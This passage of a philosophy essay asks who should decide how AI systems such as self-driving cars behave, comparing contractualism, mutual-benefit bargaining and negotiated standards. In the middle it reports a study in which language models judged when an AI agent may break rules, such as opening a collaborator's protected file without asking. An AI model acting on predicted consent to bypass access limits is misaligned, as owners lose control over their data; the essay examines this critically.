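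Giving the pedestrian a say in the decision may not protect her. Tännsjö writes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that some supporters of the all affected principle want everyone affected to have an equal chance to take part, while others want influence to match what each person has at stake. In the earlier route example, where nine passengers each gain 1 and the pedestrian loses 20, she wins only if votes are weighted by stakes.

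Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, would rather limit what a group may do to others than widen the group that decides. A legal minimum passing distance would help the pedestrian more than a vote she is bound to lose. But somebody has to choose that distance, and she has a good claim to be heard when they do.

Philosophers developed these arguments for states, not companies. People who dislike a chatbot's tone can usually switch to another chatbot, so they have a weak claim to help choose the tone. Pedestrians have a stronger claim to help decide how self-driving cars behave, because they can't avoid those cars by not buying one.

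### What a person could reasonably reject

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a different test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if principles that "no one could reasonably reject" would forbid it. A person can object to a principle because of the burden it places on her, but must withdraw the objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so, with some exceptions, many small objections can't together outweigh a large one.

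*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also bases its proposal on what people would agree to, but its ideal is mutual benefit. Self-interested parties join an agreement because each expects to be better off. The paper mentions Scanlon's test only as an alternative. This table shows how the difference matters in the route example for three sizes of the pedestrian's loss.

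| Rule | She loses 20 | She loses 5 | She loses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of comparisons | Faster route | Faster route | Faster route |
| Highest average welfare | Ordinary route | Faster route | Faster route |
| Smallest burden on any one person (Scanlon) | Ordinary route | Ordinary route | Faster route |
| Mutual benefit | Ordinary route | Ordinary route | Ordinary route |

The answers in the mutual-benefit row depend on cars taking the ordinary route unless everyone agrees to change. If cars already took the faster route, the passengers would refuse to give it up, and all three answers would reverse. Bargaining can't settle which starting point is fair.

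Scanlon's test also covers how a burden comes about. The encyclopedia compares a rule that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. People can reject the racist rule because it fails to respect them, even if the burden is no heavier. Similarly, a pedestrian might accept cars passing one metre away but reject a principle that lets companies set that distance without consulting pedestrians. Perfectly predicting her view of the distance wouldn't answer that objection. Whether the objection is reasonable depends on how hard it would be to consult pedestrians, and a carmaker has time to consult some.

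### Whether a predicted objection can replace a real one

*Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement can't bind an actual person. The neighbour whose ladder someone took without asking could make the same objection. A defender of hypothetical agreements could reply that they show what people have reason to accept, even if they don't bind anyone. That makes them useful for choosing a sensible rule, but they still don't give anyone permission to take the ladder.

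Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where everyone near a New Year's Eve party has accepted an invitation and agreed to the noise. They argue that an AI system with this information could justify an exception. If the neighbours would have agreed but nobody asked them, they would have lost the chance to set conditions, such as ending the party at one o'clock. In the route example, real passengers could also offer the pedestrian something in return for her agreement.

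Prediction is easier to defend when the person can't answer. In another of the paper's cases, an AI agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach the collaborator. The researchers tested four language models on 240 cases that AI agents might face. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, and models instructed to follow rules often got these wrong. Models instructed to simulate a negotiation got nearly all 240 cases right. But the researchers chose the correct answers themselves, using the same ideal of mutual benefit, so the results show that the models could apply that ideal, not that real owners would want their files opened.

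The paper also proposes a formula for deciding when a simulation is enough. The system picks the method that maximises

expected value of (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ − cost of the method),

where each g is one person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose that without an agreement a car would crawl behind a pedestrian, which neither she nor the passenger likes. Passing at one metre gives the passenger a gain of 8 and the pedestrian 1, so the product is 8. Passing at two metres gives them 4 and 3, so the product is 12 and the wider pass wins, although the total gain is smaller.

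If asking them carries a burden of 3 and always finds the better distance, it is worth 12 − 3 = 9. If simulating carries a burden of 1 and finds the better distance with probability p, it is worth 8 + 4p − 1. Asking is better only if p is below one half. With perfect prediction, simulating is worth 11, and the system would never ask. In the formula, the value of asking comes from its effect on the outcome, and a person's right to be asked has no weight. Levine and colleagues say that real bargaining is especially important in new situations that involve several parties and need a definite agreement, but the formula doesn't include that reason separately.

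A perfect predictor would, however, also predict what people think about being asked. If it predicted that pedestrians would, on reflection, object to companies setting passing distances without consulting them, the carmaker couldn't both follow the prediction and skip the consultation. It might also predict that they don't want to be consulted about every touch of the brakes, which would support relying on prediction for small choices. But a choice that is trivial on one drive becomes a policy when millions of cars make it every day. The carmaker could ask people about the policy and use prediction to apply it.

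### Juries, trustees and experts

People often make legitimate decisions that don't affect them. Courts remove jurors who have a stake in the case, trustees manage money for children, and expert boards approve medicines without a vote among patients. If these arrangements are acceptable, a developer who can predict pedestrians' judgements very accurately might seem entitled to decide for them.

But jurors hear from the people involved, who can usually appeal. Trustees owe the child a legal duty, and a court can remove them for neglecting it. Expert boards normally get their powers from a government that voters can replace. Hired raters owe pedestrians no such duty, and pedestrians can't replace them. The comparison does show that standing doesn't require asking every affected person. A city council could hold a hearing, use the carmaker's predictions as evidence and set a passing distance.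 Pedestrians would then have a say through council members they could vote out.

Affected people can also be mistaken or biased. In the imagined case, the predictions already correct for mistakes that reflection would remove, and if someone is misinformed, the developer can give her better information and ask again. Bias is harder to correct, because a pedestrian may want more room than is fair to everyone else. But the passenger is biased too, as is a company that sells cars to passengers, so excluding only the pedestrian would make the decision less balanced.

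### People who have learned to expect little

A harder objection is that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take this point from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone who has never had clean water may not complain about the lack of it. Satisfying such "adaptive preferences" can leave a person badly off, even if she sincerely says she is content.

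Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes that come from learning or reasoning, which leave a person better informed, from those that come from adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, which don't. They know of no obvious way to decide which changes are legitimate.

This is a reason to distrust what affected people say, but it doesn't favour predicting their judgement over asking for it, because a perfect prediction would reproduce the same adapted judgement. Prediction may even be worse, because a developer whose cars teach pedestrians to stop expecting more room helps make its own prediction come true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that optimises for people's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways.

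Asking people, rather than predicting their answers, at least allows a conversation. A researcher could show pedestrians a town where cars leave two metres when passing people and ask whether they would like the same, or survey people before the cars arrive. Some might still choose one metre. It would be wrong to assume that they had merely adapted, since a developer could use that assumption to dismiss any inconvenient answer. People who live with a condition sometimes understand it better than outsiders do, as the difference between how patients and the public value life on dialysis may suggest.

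### Agreed standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that predicting preferences is the wrong goal for developers. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is information about what they care about. They add that raters usually don't report their own preferences. A rater who marks a reply as harmless is judging it against a standard, and may personally have enjoyed a harmful one more.

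They accept reward learning for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For broader uses, they want the people with a stake in an AI system to negotiate standards suited to its role, and the system to follow those standards. For example, a personal assistant should respect its user's values but refuse to harm others on the user's behalf, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

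Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Suppose most users say they would enjoy it. Counting their answers measures enjoyment fairly well but ignores the writers' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which they say Scanlon's theory could justify. A developer could predict every user's answer perfectly and still have no reason to override the writers.

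They also argue for the approach on practical grounds, saying that a system needs less information to follow a limited set of rules than to infer everyone's preferences, and that people may find it easier to agree on rules than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. The point about agreement seems right for a ban on threats, but less so for passing distances, where people still have to agree on a number.

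The main difficulty is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies. One is that each group can use its own system if the systems have little effect on outsiders, but a pedestrian and a passenger have to share a road. Another is that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Levine's team, which includes Zhi-Xuan, later developed this approach, which brings back the problem of acting on a predicted agreement. Relying on a prediction may be unavoidable where a negotiated rule leaves a gap, but it can't give people the say that negotiation was meant to provide.

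The paper's remaining reply is that people can still bargain over minimum safety standards, and it calls for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. Such a body could set the distance a car must keep when passing pedestrians, even if passengers and pedestrians never agreed on it, provided that both had a fair chance to influence its decision.
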